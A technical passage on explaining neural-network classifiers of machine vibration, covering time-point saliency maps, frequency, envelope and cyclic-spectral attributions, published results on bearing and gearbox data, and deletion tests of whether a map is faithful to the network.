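A time-point map can look even and leave a reader with nothing to interpret, although its scores are fairly concentrated by one measure. That measure is entropy, which is low when a few features receive most of the credit. Vielhaben and colleagues calculated it for a network that recognised spoken digits. With LRP, the entropy was 6.69 over time, compared with 6.00 over frequency and 7.26 over time and frequency together. They think the sharp edges of the short segments they cut the signal into inflated the time-frequency figure. With plain gradients, time had the lowest entropy of the three.

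### Windows that start at different moments

Averaging many maps, the usual remedy when one is hard to read, requires aligned inputs, such as photographs of faces lined up by the camera. Vibration windows start at arbitrary moments, so the first outer-ring impact can fall on any of the first 112 samples. Each sample then holds an impact in about one window in 112. The average of model A's maps is about 0.009 at each sample, except in the first and last 112, where it is half that because impacts there have only one neighbour. An outer-ring fault therefore has no typical time-point map, although it does have a typical envelope spectrum.

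In real networks, the scores can also depend on where in the window the signal lies. Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, used five public data sets with one measured quantity each, including electricity demand, heart recordings and wine spectra. They placed each series at the top, middle or bottom of a larger frame of random noise and trained networks on all three versions. They then compared how the attribution methods ranked the same points in the three positions, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

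| Integrated Gradients, mean τ | Electricity demand | Wine | Italian electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (reads the series step by step) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Transformer | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |

The convolutional network is the model most similar to the classifiers that engineers train on vibration data, and its rankings were nearly unrelated from one position to the next. Feature permutation, which shuffles values and records the change in output, did better for that network on electricity demand and wine (0.48 and 0.45) but no better than chance on the Italian data. None of these series is a vibration signal or has repeating impacts, but the test is easy to repeat on a machine. An engineer can slide the window by a few hundred samples and compare the scores where the two windows overlap. If the ranking changes a great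 deal while the diagnosis stays the same, there is little reason to rely on the details of either map.

### Noise

In the worked example the quiet samples were exactly zero, which never happens on a real machine. Suppose the 18 impacts in 2,000 samples are mixed with random noise of the same total power, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, so that the noise has a variance of 0.009 per sample. Model B then gives a total of about 36, half of which goes to noise. At ten times that noise power, the level in the simulation by Li and colleagues described earlier, the impacts receive about 9% of the credit. At that level, about five samples of pure noise would reach nine tenths of an impact's height, so the map would contain false impacts that look real.

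*LiteInception* shows something similar on sensor records from aircraft engines. Without added noise, all four attribution methods gave structured maps, and the high scores from Grad-CAM and occlusion fell on peaks and troughs of the curves, for example in the cylinder-head temperatures. Under heavy noise, the gradient scores became nearly uniform, the Grad-CAM peak spread over the whole record, and the occlusion scores flattened out. Even on clean data, the methods did not agree very closely. For an engine failure, plain gradients marked the stretch from 29% to 86% of the record, Integrated Gradients 25% to 86%, Grad-CAM 33% to 74% and occlusion 62% to 84%. All four overlap only from 62% to 74%.

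Noise does not harm every map equally, though. Model A multiplies samples one period apart, and random noise at one moment is unrelated to noise a period later. At the higher noise level, noise has a typical size of 0.3 in the raw signal but typically scores about 0.06 in model A's map, where the impacts still average about 1. The map of a model that uses the rhythm can therefore be cleaner than the signal itself, and may show impacts that an engineer can't pick out by eye in the signal. The gain would be smaller for real impacts, which ring over dozens of samples and are less sharp than these.

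*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024), a review, describes Multilayer Grad-CAM, a variant designed to improve on the coarse resolution of ordinary Grad-CAM. In the reported experiments, it highlighted regularly recurring impulses in the time signal. An engineer could usefully measure the spacing between these marks and compare it with BPFO. But the marks can't show whether the network used that spacing, because Model B marks the impacts too.

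### Removing samples from a signal that rings

Replacing samples with background values works best when each sample carries separate information, but neighbouring samples in vibration data are largely redundant. Ringing at 2,870 Hz, sampled at 12 kHz, has about four samples per cycle, and in a clean ring-down any two neighbouring samples determine the next. Removing one sample therefore loses almost no information about the impact.

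Replacing a sample may still change the output because the replacement adds something to the signal. Setting a sample to zero is the same as adding a spike of equal size and opposite sign. A spike one sample long contains all frequencies equally, as a sharp knock does. So an edit meant to remove evidence of a fault can add something that resembles a fault, and the score then combines both effects.

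Patches reduce the number of edits but leave a step at each end where the replacement does not meet the signal. If the patches are of equal length, the steps are evenly spaced. At 12 kHz, patches of 100 samples have edges at a rate of 120 Hz, and patches of 112 samples at about 107 Hz, almost exactly the outer-ring fault rate of the CWRU bearing. A given network may or may not react to these steps, which would need testing, but it is easy to avoid patch lengths close to a fault period.

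Vielhaben and colleagues warn that in deletion tests, a drop in the output may come from the lost information or from artefacts of the edit. One proposed remedy, in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021), is to replace each value with one built from the same sensor's values at adjacent times, instead of a fixed baseline. This substitute is plausible for a temperature or a pulse rate, which changes slowly. But ringing at several thousand hertz averages close to zero over a whole cycle, so the method would bring back the flat line it was meant to avoid. The paper also notes that score maps of long sequences quickly become daunting to read, so its method tries to mark as few points as possible. A few marked samples are easier to read than 2,000 shades of colour, but they still identify only points in time.

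### What pooling and slopes do to the map

Some of the difficulty comes from max pooling, a step in which classifiers of this type keep only the stronger of two neighbouring responses after each layer. When the slope is computed backwards through the network, it passes only through the response that was kept. Two neighbouring samples of the same ring-down can therefore get very different slopes, which makes the saliency map look jagged where the signal is smooth.

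The last pooling step has a larger effect. In the network that Chen and colleagues used for their SHEP experiments, each of the 1,024 channels in the final convolutional layer passes on only its largest value in the entire window. Suppose a simple model did this with four impacts of height 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. Integrated Gradients would give the first impact a score of 1 and the others 0, because the first remains the largest as the signal is scaled up from zero. A little noise could make another impact the largest and give it the whole score. Shapley values would give each impact between 0.24 and 0.26, which describes four nearly equal impacts much better. A gradient-based map with one bright impact and seventeen dark ones therefore does not show that the bright one was unusual.

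Grad-CAM has the opposite problem. Its map is smooth, but each score covers about 180 samples, and an inner-ring fault produces two or three impacts in that span. The map therefore cannot show the individual impacts or the spacing between them.

Tests with known answers support the suspicion that attribution methods miss information the network uses. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) built artificial series in which the informative points were known in advance and trained several types of network on them to an accuracy above 95%. Most combinations of network and attribution method failed to identify which features mattered over time. Part of this failure would not occur with a single accelerometer, because the series had many channels, and in some data sets the methods found the right moments but not the informative channel.

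### The absence of another fault

Shapley-type methods also give credit for the absence of another fault's impacts. In the frequency domain, they assign that credit to the frequency at which the missing fault would have rung, as the SHEP simulation showed.

A time-point map has no single place to show that inner-ring impacts are absent. Suppose the background contains five inner-ring recordings. Credit for the absence of their impacts falls on the samples where the impacts occur in those recordings. Five windows of 2,000 samples contain 135 inner-ring impacts in total, and if each rings for about 40 samples, the ringing takes up 5,400 samples across only 2,000 positions. The credit is therefore spread thinly over nearly the whole window, on top of whatever the outer-ring impacts received. Methods that only mask or rescale parts of the window avoid this clutter, but Chen and colleagues found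 that they miss the contribution of absence altogether.

### A simulation with known components

All these effects can act on a real recording at once, and nobody knows for certain what a network trained on real recordings uses to classify them. The CS-SHAP study of 2025 therefore tested several explanation methods on simulated faults. Chen and colleagues describe the simulation in SHEP, with a sampling rate of 10 kHz and windows of 2,000 samples. Each window contains two trains of decaying impulses. One train appears in all three classes, so it cannot help distinguish them.

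| Component | Class | Ringing | Repetition rate | Impacts per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | all three | 1.5 kHz | 50 Hz | 10 |
| Healthy | healthy | random, 1 to 4 kHz | random, 20 to 200 Hz | 4 to 40 |
| Fault 1 | fault 1 | 2.5 kHz | 100 Hz | 20 |
| Fault 2 | fault 2 | 3.5 kHz | 125 Hz | 25 |

The height of the impulses varies at random between 0.8 and 1, and the point in the cycle where the ringing starts is also random. Random noise as powerful as the signal (0 dB) is added throughout. The researchers made 5,000 windows per class, trained a convolutional network on 70% of them and tested it on the rest. It misclassified one of the 4,500 test windows, an accuracy of 99.98%.

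With a network this good and components this well defined, a useful explanation should pick out the fault's component and ignore the shared one. CS-SHAP reports that neither Grad-CAM nor SHAP did this clearly when scoring the signal over time. It attributes this to varying impulse timings, which leave the scores marking moments with no evident link to the fault. Scores over frequencies did separate the components on the same kind of data. SHEP reports that time-domain SHAP can work where fault features are prominent and noise is low, and that time-domain explanations mostly highlight the moments of impact.

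The explanation from timing fits what happens on real machines, but it sits badly with the formula in print. Each component is

c(t) = Σ_k exp(−β(t − k/f_m)) · sin(2π · f_c · (t − k/f_m) + φ)

where f_m is the repetition rate, f_c the frequency of the ringing and k counts the impulses. The formula has a random φ, which shifts the ringing within its cycle, but no random delay. Every train starts at time zero, so the impulses of fault 1 fall on the same samples in each window that has this fault. Only the healthy class, with its random repetition rate, would have varying timings.

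If the program follows the formula, the maps are unclear because impulses overlap, not because their timing varies. Fault 1 has an impulse every 100 samples and the shared component has one every 200, so all ten shared impulses coincide with an impulse of the fault. For fault 2, with an impulse every 80 samples, five of the ten coincide. A time-point map cannot give a high score to one component and zero to the other when both occupy the same samples. The code is public, and anyone building on the time-domain result should check whether the program shifts the trains. If it does, the varying timings are enough to explain the unclear maps. Otherwise, the simulation still shows that time-point maps fail to separate overlapping components, but it is not evidence about timing.

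The two simulated faults differ in both the pitch of their ringing and their repetition rate, so the network could have reached 99.98% using either difference. Scores on the moments of impact are compatible with both, so they don't show which one it used.

### Where time-point maps are useful

A time-point map shows when the evidence for a prediction occurred, and for some faults and some mistakes that is what engineers need to know. The clearest case is an event that happens once. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) applied Grad-CAM to PhaseNet, a network that finds small earthquakes in recordings of ground motion. An earthquake sends out a fast P wave and a slower S wave, which reach the sensor as two separate bursts. The researchers laid the map over recordings of true events and of noise to see which stretch of time had supported a detection. They considered ordinary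 Grad-CAM adequate, although it is coarse, because there are only two bursts and both are long.

Some machines also operate in single events. A high-voltage circuit breaker switches off a current by releasing a spring, and a damper brakes the moving parts. Every recording begins with the same mechanical action, so a given millisecond corresponds to the same stage of the operation each time, unlike in a bearing recording. Hsu, Frusque and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Guided Unsupervised Fault Diagnostics for High-Voltage Circuit Breakers*, recorded opening operations of one breaker in a laboratory with normal and faulty springs and dampers. They trained a network on healthy recordings only, grouped the recordings by the network's internal representations of them, and used Integrated Gradients to see what set each group apart.

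For the degraded damper, high scores fell between 100 and 300 milliseconds at high frequencies, and the recording contained an extra burst of vibration at about 200 milliseconds. An expert can connect that moment to a stage of the breaker's movement. The scores were for spectrograms, which split a signal by time and frequency, and the researchers had summarised the scores in steps of 100 milliseconds. Subtracting a healthy spectrogram from the faulty one already revealed the burst, so the attribution's contribution was evidence that the grouping depended on the burst.

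Even for single events, a map that looks right can mislead. Vielhaben and colleagues examined a network that classified single heartbeats. For a normal beat, the scores over time fell on the sharp central spike, where a cardiologist would look. When they expressed the same scores over frequencies, a large part belonged to the average level of the signal, which is not a medical criterion. The average level had the highest score in 44.3% of test recordings.

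Time-point maps are better at exposing some problems in the data. In another experiment, Vielhaben and colleagues added noise to every recording of the spoken digit zero and to no other digit. The network learned this shortcut and classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the speaker had said. The only visible difference between its time-point map and that of a normally trained network was high scores at the beginning and end of the recording, where nobody was speaking. Identifying the shortcut required attributions over frequency, but high scores on parts without speech are reason enough to distrust a classification.

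The same check suits vibration data. If a loose cable interrupts the accelerometer's signal for a few milliseconds, a map may show that the alarm depends on the interruption. With a zero background, however, a dropout to exactly zero scores zero and doesn't appear on the map. A background of healthy recordings makes it visible.

Averaging erases the fault, but it also helps to find artefacts at the edges of the window. Real impacts can fall anywhere in a window, so an average map over several hundred windows should be roughly level, perhaps with lower ends, as model A's was. High scores at the ends suggest that the network reacts to how the windows were cut, filtered or padded. Balestra and colleagues saw a related pattern in their data, where the latest points in the series tended to receive more importance than the others.

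Slow machines are another candidate because their impacts are few and far apart. Suppose the CWRU bearing turned once a second instead of 30 times. An outer-ring fault would then cause an impact about every 3,350 samples, or about seven in two seconds of recording. An engineer could check each mark against the signal and measure the gaps directly. A window of 2,000 samples would hold at most one impact, so a network that still gave a confident outer-ring diagnosis could not have used the repetition rate. The map would show whether the single impact or something else had raised the network's output.

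## Expressing the explanation in frequencies instead of time points

Engineers look for signs of a fault in the frequencies of a vibration signal, but a network trained on raw vibration accepts only time samples. A domain mapping puts a reversible transform in front of the trained network, so that an attribution method can score frequencies while the network still receives an ordinary vibration signal and needs no retraining.

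### A transform in front of an unchanged network

Suppose again that the window x holds 2,000 samples from the CWRU motor and that f(x) is the classifier's "outer-ring fault" output.

1. Transform the window into a readable part z and a remainder r. For an ordinary spectrum, z can be the strengths of the window's 1,001 frequencies and r their phases, the points in their cycles at which they start.
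2. Put the inverse transform in front of the network. The combined model rebuilds the signal from z and r and passes it on: f̃(z; r) = f(T⁻¹(z, r)).
3. Apply an attribution method to f̃, with the entries of z as the parts to score. The background goes through the same transform.

For the unaltered window, the combined model gives exactly the same output as f, because the inverse transform returns the original samples. Decker and colleagues, who define domain mapping in this form, require only that the inverse transform restores the original signal. They do not require every pair (z, r) to be the transform of some signal, and the lack of this requirement causes most of the problems described below.

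The phases are necessary because the strengths of the frequencies alone do not determine a signal. On average, random noise has the same even spread of frequencies as a sharp knock and differs from it only in its phases.

Vielhaben and colleagues describe the same construction for any invertible linear transform and call it a virtual inspection layer. It can sit before the first layer of a network or between two later ones. For the ordinary spectrum they derived a shortcut that starts from time-point scores R_n, here with the sign and scaling that follow from their definitions:

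R_k = (a_k/√N) · Σ_n cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) · R_n/x_n

where a_k is the strength of frequency k, φ_k its phase and N the number of samples. Every sample is a sum of waves, and the formula divides its score among the waves according to how much each one adds to that sample. The total stays the same, and the extra computation is negligible. With these methods, a frequency map is therefore a rearrangement of the time-point map and the signal.

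Expressing the scores over frequencies instead of time points can help a reader a great deal. In the test with four sine waves, the time-point scores covered the whole window evenly, but 94% of the positive credit over frequencies fell on the ones that determined the answer. With strong noise the share was 80%. The test was easy, though, and the network was so close to linear that three attribution methods scored equally well.

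Models A and B from the worked example show what the rearrangement adds. If the window wraps round at its end, their outputs are

A = Σ_k P_k · cos(2π · f_k/f_m)  and  B = Σ_k P_k

where P_k is the power at frequency f_k and f_m the repetition rate that model A looks for. Integrated Gradients with a zero background gives each frequency its own term in the sum. For perfectly even impacts, all the power lies at multiples of f_m, where the cosine is 1, so the two maps are identical once more. Noise separates them. Model B gives noise positive scores everywhere, while model A gives it negative scores halfway between the multiples of f_m. The evidence that a model prefers one rhythm then lies at frequencies where the fault has no power, which a reader who checks only the peaks will miss.

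In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) extended Integrated Gradients to any invertible, differentiable transform, including those that produce complex numbers, so the scores cover both strength and phase. For the ordinary spectrum, their method is equivalent to a virtual inspection layer. They applied it to a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a window where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the scores fell on the heart rate and its double. In another, where it was off by 26.78, they fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. An engineer checking a bearing alarm similarly wants to know whether the network relied on frequencies related to the bearing.

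### The envelope version

Bearing analysts mostly read the envelope spectrum, so Decker and colleagues chose it as the readable part. With H for the Hilbert transform and F for the Fourier transform, which computes a spectrum, their mapping is

z = F(|x + i·H(x)|),  r = arg(x + i·H(x))

and its inverse is

x = F⁻¹(z) · cos(r)

At each moment, x + i·H(x) is a complex number whose length is the envelope and whose angle is the position within the ringing cycle. Multiplying the length by the cosine of the angle gives back the original sample. Because r stays fixed, the inverse is linear in z and can be added as a linear layer at the front of the network. Any attribution method for neural networks can then be applied to the extended network.

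A fully connected network missed the real Paderborn fault that the convolutional network had recognised by its BPFO peak, and its attributions fell on several peaks unrelated to BPFO. The researchers also used these attributions to calculate alignment scores for whole models.

A high score at BPFO does not by itself show that the model relies on that repetition rate. Suppose model B, which measures energy, receives a fault signal with envelope 1 + cos(2πmt), where m equals BPFO. The average squared signal is half the average squared envelope, ½ · (1 + ½) = ¾. Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to the constant part of the envelope and ¼ to BPFO, so a third of the credit goes to the fault frequency. This score is correct because the variation at BPFO adds energy, but the model would respond just as strongly to any other repetition rate.

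The vibration-concepts method of Decker and colleagues directly tests a network's sensitivity to the modulation rate. It simulates resonances modulated at BPFO and others modulated at random frequencies, then compares the two sets to measure how sensitive the network is to the BPFO pattern. Model B should show no such sensitivity. An engineer who wants to claim that a network uses the characteristic frequency needs a comparison like this as well as a map.

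### Four ways to lay out the same window

Researchers have combined SHAP with four readable parts, which Chen and colleagues list in the SHEP paper.

| Scores over | Readable part | Remainder | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | power at each frequency | phases | resonances and steady tones | the repetition rate, except as sidebands |
| Envelope spectrum | power of the envelope at each frequency | ringing angle, average envelope, envelope phases | the repetition rate | the pitch of the ringing, steady tones |
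| Time and frequency | power in each band at each moment | phases | when each band was active | the repetition rate, except as the spacing of stripes |
| Carrier and modulation (cyclic-spectral) | power of each band's fluctuation at each rate | two sets of phases | which resonance repeats at which rate | when anything happened |

The cyclic-spectral transform cuts the window into short overlapping segments and computes the spectrum of each. The squared magnitudes of these spectra show how the power in each frequency band rises and falls over time. A second Fourier transform, taken along time, finds the rates at which the power fluctuates. The result is roughly an envelope spectrum for each band.

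Chen and colleagues simulate windows of 2,000 samples at 10 kHz, and their grid sizes imply carrier bands 200 Hz apart and modulation frequencies about 5 Hz apart. The map therefore has fine resolution in modulation frequency, which identifies the bearing part, and coarse resolution in carrier frequency. It has 2,678 cells, more than the window has samples, so the cells need to be grouped into patches.

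Maps over time and frequency lose frequency resolution as they gain time resolution. Vielhaben and colleagues measured this loss on their sine-wave test. The share of attribution on the correct frequencies was 0.94 with the whole window, 0.80 with segments half as long, 0.67 with a quarter and 0.36 with a tenth. In a CWRU window, segments a tenth of the window long would put the frequencies 60 Hz apart. The sine waves were steady, so the test had no events to locate in time, and short segments would be more useful for a machine with isolated events.

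Window length limits all four. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* uses 16-millisecond windows from the Paderborn rig, which give an envelope spectrum with steps of 62.5 Hz, so BPFO (76.32 Hz) and BPFI (123.68 Hz) fall in neighbouring steps. Four seconds of signal would give steps of 0.25 Hz. If a network's windows are that short, an engineer should compute the envelope spectrum from a longer recording and use the map only to see which region the network relied on.

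Looking at carrier and modulation together can also be useful without neural networks. *Experimental and Signal Processing Techniques for Fault Diagnosis* (2026) describes tests of a small wind turbine's generator at 400 revolutions per minute. The raw time signal did not clearly distinguish the damaged generator from the undamaged one. Spectral correlation, a close relative of the cyclic-spectral map, showed a component at 0.4 times the shaft speed in the damaged generator, both in a wind tunnel and on a test rig. The researchers consider this compatible with a defect in the bearing cage, which turns at a little under half the shaft speed. At 400 revolutions per minute, the component is at about 2.7 Hz, so a window of a sixth of a second would hold less than half a cycle of it.

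### Cyclic-spectral scores on three data sets

CS-SHAP computes SHAP values over the cyclic-spectral map. Chen and colleagues tested it on the simulation described earlier, on CWRU and on private helical gearbox data. They write each signal component as a pair, such as (BPFO, 2.87), which gives the modulation frequency in hertz and the carrier frequency in kilohertz.

In the simulation, the carriers of the two faults are 1 kHz apart, so a plain frequency map separates them easily. The envelope spectrum is more ambiguous because the component shared by all classes repeats at 50 Hz, and some of its multiples (100, 200 and 300 Hz) are also the first three peaks of fault 1. A score at 100 Hz could therefore belong to either. On the cyclic-spectral map, the shared component lies at 1.5 kHz and fault 1 at 2.5 kHz, so they don't overlap. For a fault-2 window, the scores on this map correctly attributed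 the prediction to the presence of fault 2 and the absence of fault 1, and none of it to the shared component.

On CWRU, the plain frequency version confused two fault components near 3.3 kHz, while the cyclic-spectral version could use their modulation to tell them apart. Finer frequency steps would have helped little, because a ringing that fades as fast as the one Li and colleagues simulated spreads over a band about 290 Hz wide, even with a longer window. Resonances 100 Hz apart therefore overlap in the spectrum.

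The CWRU frequency maps are less reassuring. The healthy motor hums steadily at 360 Hz, and Chen and colleagues report in the SHEP paper that SHAP counted the absence of this hum as evidence for the fault in inner-ring and ball-fault windows. They present this as a strength of SHAP, but an engineer would not diagnose a pitted ring from a missing hum, so the result is also a reason to ask why the hum is missing.

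For the gearbox, they list these components:

| Condition | Carrier | Modulation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 630 Hz | none |
| Healthy | 1,260 Hz | 60 Hz |
| Healthy | 30 Hz | 60 Hz |
| Wear | 1,260 Hz | 7.683 Hz |
| Pitting | 630 Hz | 30 Hz |
| Pitting | 630 Hz | 7.683 Hz |
| Tooth crack | 1,100 and 2,100 Hz | 7.683 Hz |

The spectrum and the envelope spectrum fail on this machine in different ways. In the spectrum, pitting has the same 630 Hz carrier as healthy gears, and wear has the same 1,260 Hz carrier. In the envelope spectrum, all three faults share a peak at 7.683 Hz. Every row of the table has its own place on the cyclic-spectral map, which makes the gearbox the best argument for using one. (The paper's text gives wear and pitting a common carrier, which the list contradicts.)

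Two details weaken the gearbox result. The CS-SHAP paper gives the sampling rate as 12 kHz, but the SHEP paper gives it as 5 kHz. At 12 kHz, 7.683 Hz is only about one step of the spectrum from no modulation. At 5 kHz, a window of 2,000 samples resolves 2.5 Hz, so the separation is much more reliable. The 30 Hz carrier with a 60 Hz modulation is also suspicious, since an envelope cannot vary faster than the wave it encloses. It is probably an ordinary 30 Hz tone, whose power rises and falls twice per cycle when measured in segments much shorter than a cycle. The transform records this as a modulation.

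### Signals that no machine produces

An attribution method that changes some entries of z but not r can feed the network a signal that no machine would produce. Integrated Gradients with a flat zero background avoids this problem because it scales all of z down together. Shapley methods and masking change entries one at a time, so they produce hybrid signals.

For example, setting the constant part of the envelope 1 + cos(2πmt) to zero leaves cos(2πmt), which is negative half the time. An envelope cannot be negative, so the rebuilt signal has the envelope |cos(2πmt)|, which repeats at twice the original rate. Removing the average of a BPFO pattern therefore creates a pattern at 215.1 Hz. Chen and colleagues' mapping avoids this by subtracting the average first and keeping it in the remainder.

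Abruptly setting frequencies to zero in the ordinary spectrum can add oscillations to the signal. In *FLEXtime*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) isolated the band from 124 to 130 Hz in a recording of a man saying "one". Setting all other frequencies to zero produced oscillations in roughly the first 2,800 samples that a proper band-pass filter did not produce. *FreqRISE* (2024) switches frequencies on and off in this way. FLEXtime instead splits the signal with a bank of band-pass filters and learns which few bands preserve the prediction.

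Brüsch and colleagues tested the methods on artificial signals with known informative bands, scoring them by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. FLEXtime reached 0.90, and a similar method that learned a mask over single frequencies reached 0.10. They attribute the gap partly to FLEXtime having fewer parts to learn. FreqRISE reached 0.94, so the artefacts from its sharp edges did not ruin its maps on that task.

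Keeping the phases fixed can also hide evidence, because they carry much of the timing of the impacts. If a method inserts the amplitudes of a fault's ringing into a healthy recording but keeps the healthy phases, the ringing spreads across the window instead of arriving in separate knocks. A network that relies on the knocks may barely respond, in which case the score will understate the band's contribution.

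Researchers deal with this in different ways. Decker and colleagues deliberately use the remainder to restrict the scores to the part that engineers read. Kechris and colleagues score strength and phase together. Chen and colleagues seem to score the phases as an additional part. Their finest frequency map has 335 parts, made up of 334 groups of three frequencies and one part for all the phases. The phase score is worth reporting beside every map, because a large value means that much of the evidence lies outside the plot.

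If the remainder stays fixed, an engineer can make a similar check with a real recording b as the background:

f(x) − f(b) = [f̃(z; r) − f̃(z_b; r)] + [f̃(z_b; r) − f(b)]

An attribution map whose values add up exactly distributes only the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of the remainder, which takes one extra run of the network to compute. Suppose f(x) is 1, f(b) is 0, and the healthy envelope combined with the window's own ringing angle still gives 0.7. The envelope map then explains 0.3 of the alarm, and the network probably relies on the pitch of the ringing.

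### Components that researchers found by eye

In the simulation, Chen and colleagues knew which components belonged to which fault because they had put them there. For CWRU and the gearbox, they marked the prominent components in plots of each class and then checked whether the scores fell on them. Such agreement is easy to get because a prominent component holds much of the signal's energy, so even model B, which contains no information about faults, would give it a high score.

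The networks reached 100% test accuracy on both machines, so accuracy does not help to choose between explanations. The CWRU task had 119 windows per class, all with pits of one size under one load. Under such uniform conditions, a network could succeed using any one of several components, and nobody knows which it used. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in the SHEP paper that evaluation on real data is difficult because the fault logic is not known and quantitative measures are lacking. Their results are good evidence that a cyclic-spectral map can separate components that simpler maps merge, but much weaker evidence that the map identifies what a network trained on real machines relies on.

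### Faults outside the chosen view

A readable part that suits one fault can hide another. Unbalance, an uneven distribution of mass around the shaft, produces an almost pure tone at the shaft speed. A pure tone has a constant envelope, so an envelope map can place credit for it only at 0 Hz. The version that moves the average into the remainder shows nothing for the tone. The 360 Hz hum of the healthy CWRU motor disappears from an envelope map for the same reason.

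Kechris and colleagues warn that a badly chosen domain produces clean-looking maps that may mislead. They suggest combining several transforms and selecting them automatically, but leave both to future work. Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on the task and is beyond the scope of their study. An engineer can compute at least two maps, including one over plain frequencies, which shows tones and resonances without assuming that anything repeats. If the network raises a confident alarm but neither map has a clear peak, it may be responding to a fault that neither map shows well or to a flaw in the data.

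Training the network on spectra would make domain mapping unnecessary. Brito, Susto and colleagues (2022), in *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI*, did this for unbalance, misalignment, looseness, and bearing and gear faults. They created training examples by adding synthetic fault patterns to recordings of the real machine, and Grad-CAM then marked frequencies directly. The method is simple, but an engineer who already runs a raw-signal network would learn little about that network from a second one trained on spectra. When Vielhaben and colleagues trained two speech classifiers of the same design, one on raw sound and one on spectra, the correlation between their frequency scores averaged only 0.43.

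### Choosing a view

The outer-ring fault frequency (BPFO) changes with shaft speed, so maps from different speeds are comparable only after dividing each map's modulation frequencies by its shaft speed. This puts the CWRU outer-ring fault at 3.585 in every map.

If the shaft speed changes within a window, the spectral peaks smear. A 5% change moves BPFO by about 5 Hz and its tenth multiple by more than 50 Hz. Resampling the signal at equal steps of shaft angle corrects this, but it requires a record of the speed, and reversing it restores the signal only approximately. Kechris and colleagues guarantee correct attribution totals only for transforms with exact inverses, so their guarantee does not cover this resampling. Brito and colleagues restrict their method to steady operation.

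The times in the table are the seconds SHEP took for one simulated window, from the coarsest patches to the finest. Chen and colleagues excluded gradient methods because the transforms can disrupt gradients. One likely cause is squaring the strengths, because the square root that reverses it has an infinite slope at zero. The gradient option in the table therefore applies to the versions without squaring.

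| Situation | Scores over | Reason or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pit in a bearing ring, geometry known | envelope spectrum | peaks can be compared with BPFO and BPFI |
| Unbalance, misalignment, looseness | frequency | tones at multiples of shaft speed, which an envelope map can miss |
| Gear faults, or faults with a common resonance or rate | carrier and modulation | separates what the simpler maps merge |
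| One-off events | time and frequency | keeps the moment of the event |
| Unknown fault | frequency, then carrier and modulation | also check the effect of the remainder |
| Speed differs between windows | envelope spectrum, or carrier and modulation | divide modulation frequencies by shaft speed |
| Speed changes within a window | time and frequency | short segments limit the smearing but blur frequencies |
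| Explanation needed at once, gradients available | frequency or envelope spectrum | little more than a time-point map |
| A few seconds, outputs only | envelope spectrum, or frequency in coarse patches | 0.23 to 2.40 s; 0.38 to 11.55 s |
| Minutes per alarm, outputs only | carrier and modulation, or time and frequency | 3.41 to 130.17 s; 3.64 to 162.48 s |

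## Testing whether an explanation is true to the model

An engineer who receives an outer-ring alarm and a map with a peak at BPFO has three things to check: whether the map reflects how the network reached its diagnosis, whether the network relied on vibration from the fault, and whether the bearing is damaged. The answers can differ. Suppose a network recognises outer-ring recordings by a hum from the test rig. A map that marks the hum explains this network correctly, although the network learned the wrong signal, and the diagnosis may still be right. A map with a peak at BPFO would look more convincing but would misrepresent how the network made its diagnosis.

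Faithfulness is only about whether the map matches the network. Sarpong and Commey define it as reporting what the model does, not what a person would do with the same input. They note that researchers measure it in several ways that aren't equivalent. One is to check whether the scores add up to the change in output, but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both pass by construction. More informative tests alter the window or the network and compare the result with the map.

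### Deleting the top-ranked parts

The most common test removes the highest-scoring parts of a window and plots the network's output.

1. Divide the window into patches and rank them by average score, keeping the signs so that the patches that raised the fault output come first. For a frequency map, rank frequency bands.
2. Replace the top patch with background values, run the network and record the probability of the fault. Continue down the ranking.
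3. Repeat the deletion several times in random order.
4. For the insertion test, start from the background and restore the patches, highest-ranked first.

An outer-ring window of 2,000 samples might contain 18 impacts that each ring for about 40 samples, so the ringing fills 720 samples, or 36% of the window. If the network relies on the impacts and the map is faithful, the fault probability should collapse by the time the top-ranked 36% of samples have been deleted. If deleting samples in ranked order lowers the probability no faster than deleting them at random, the map fails the test.

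The random order matters because removing large parts of any signal tends to lower a network's confidence. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) measures the gap between ranked and random curves on 30 sales series and repeats the test with five draws of background data. The deletion gap stayed between 0.216 and 0.263, so the result did not depend on one lucky draw. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, compare the ranked curve with its reverse instead. Their degradation score is the average gap between the two:

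DS = (1/m) · Σ_i [p_low(i) − p_high(i)]

Here p_high(i) is the probability of the predicted class after i deletions from the top of the ranking, p_low(i) is the same probability after i deletions from the bottom, and m is the number of deletions. A score near 1 is ideal, 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means the ranking is closer to reversed than correct.

Because impacts repeat, the shape of the curves also depends on the network. A network that detects the pitch of the ringing may need only one or two impacts, so deletion barely affects its output until nearly all 18 are gone, while insertion raises it almost at once. For a network that uses the rhythm, such as model A in the earlier example, the order of equally ranked impacts also affects the curves. Deleting eight alternate impacts takes model A's output from 17 to 1, but deleting eight neighbouring ones leaves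 it at 8. The map gives these impacts equal scores, so both orders are consistent with it. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026), a study of electrical waveforms, deletes tied blocks in order of position and counts the ties. For bearings, averaging over several random orders of the ties would be safer.

### What the deletion leaves behind

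*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) points out that a window with missing parts is unlike the training data, so the network's response to it may be unreliable. In vibration data, the steps at the edges of zeroed patches can also resemble impacts.

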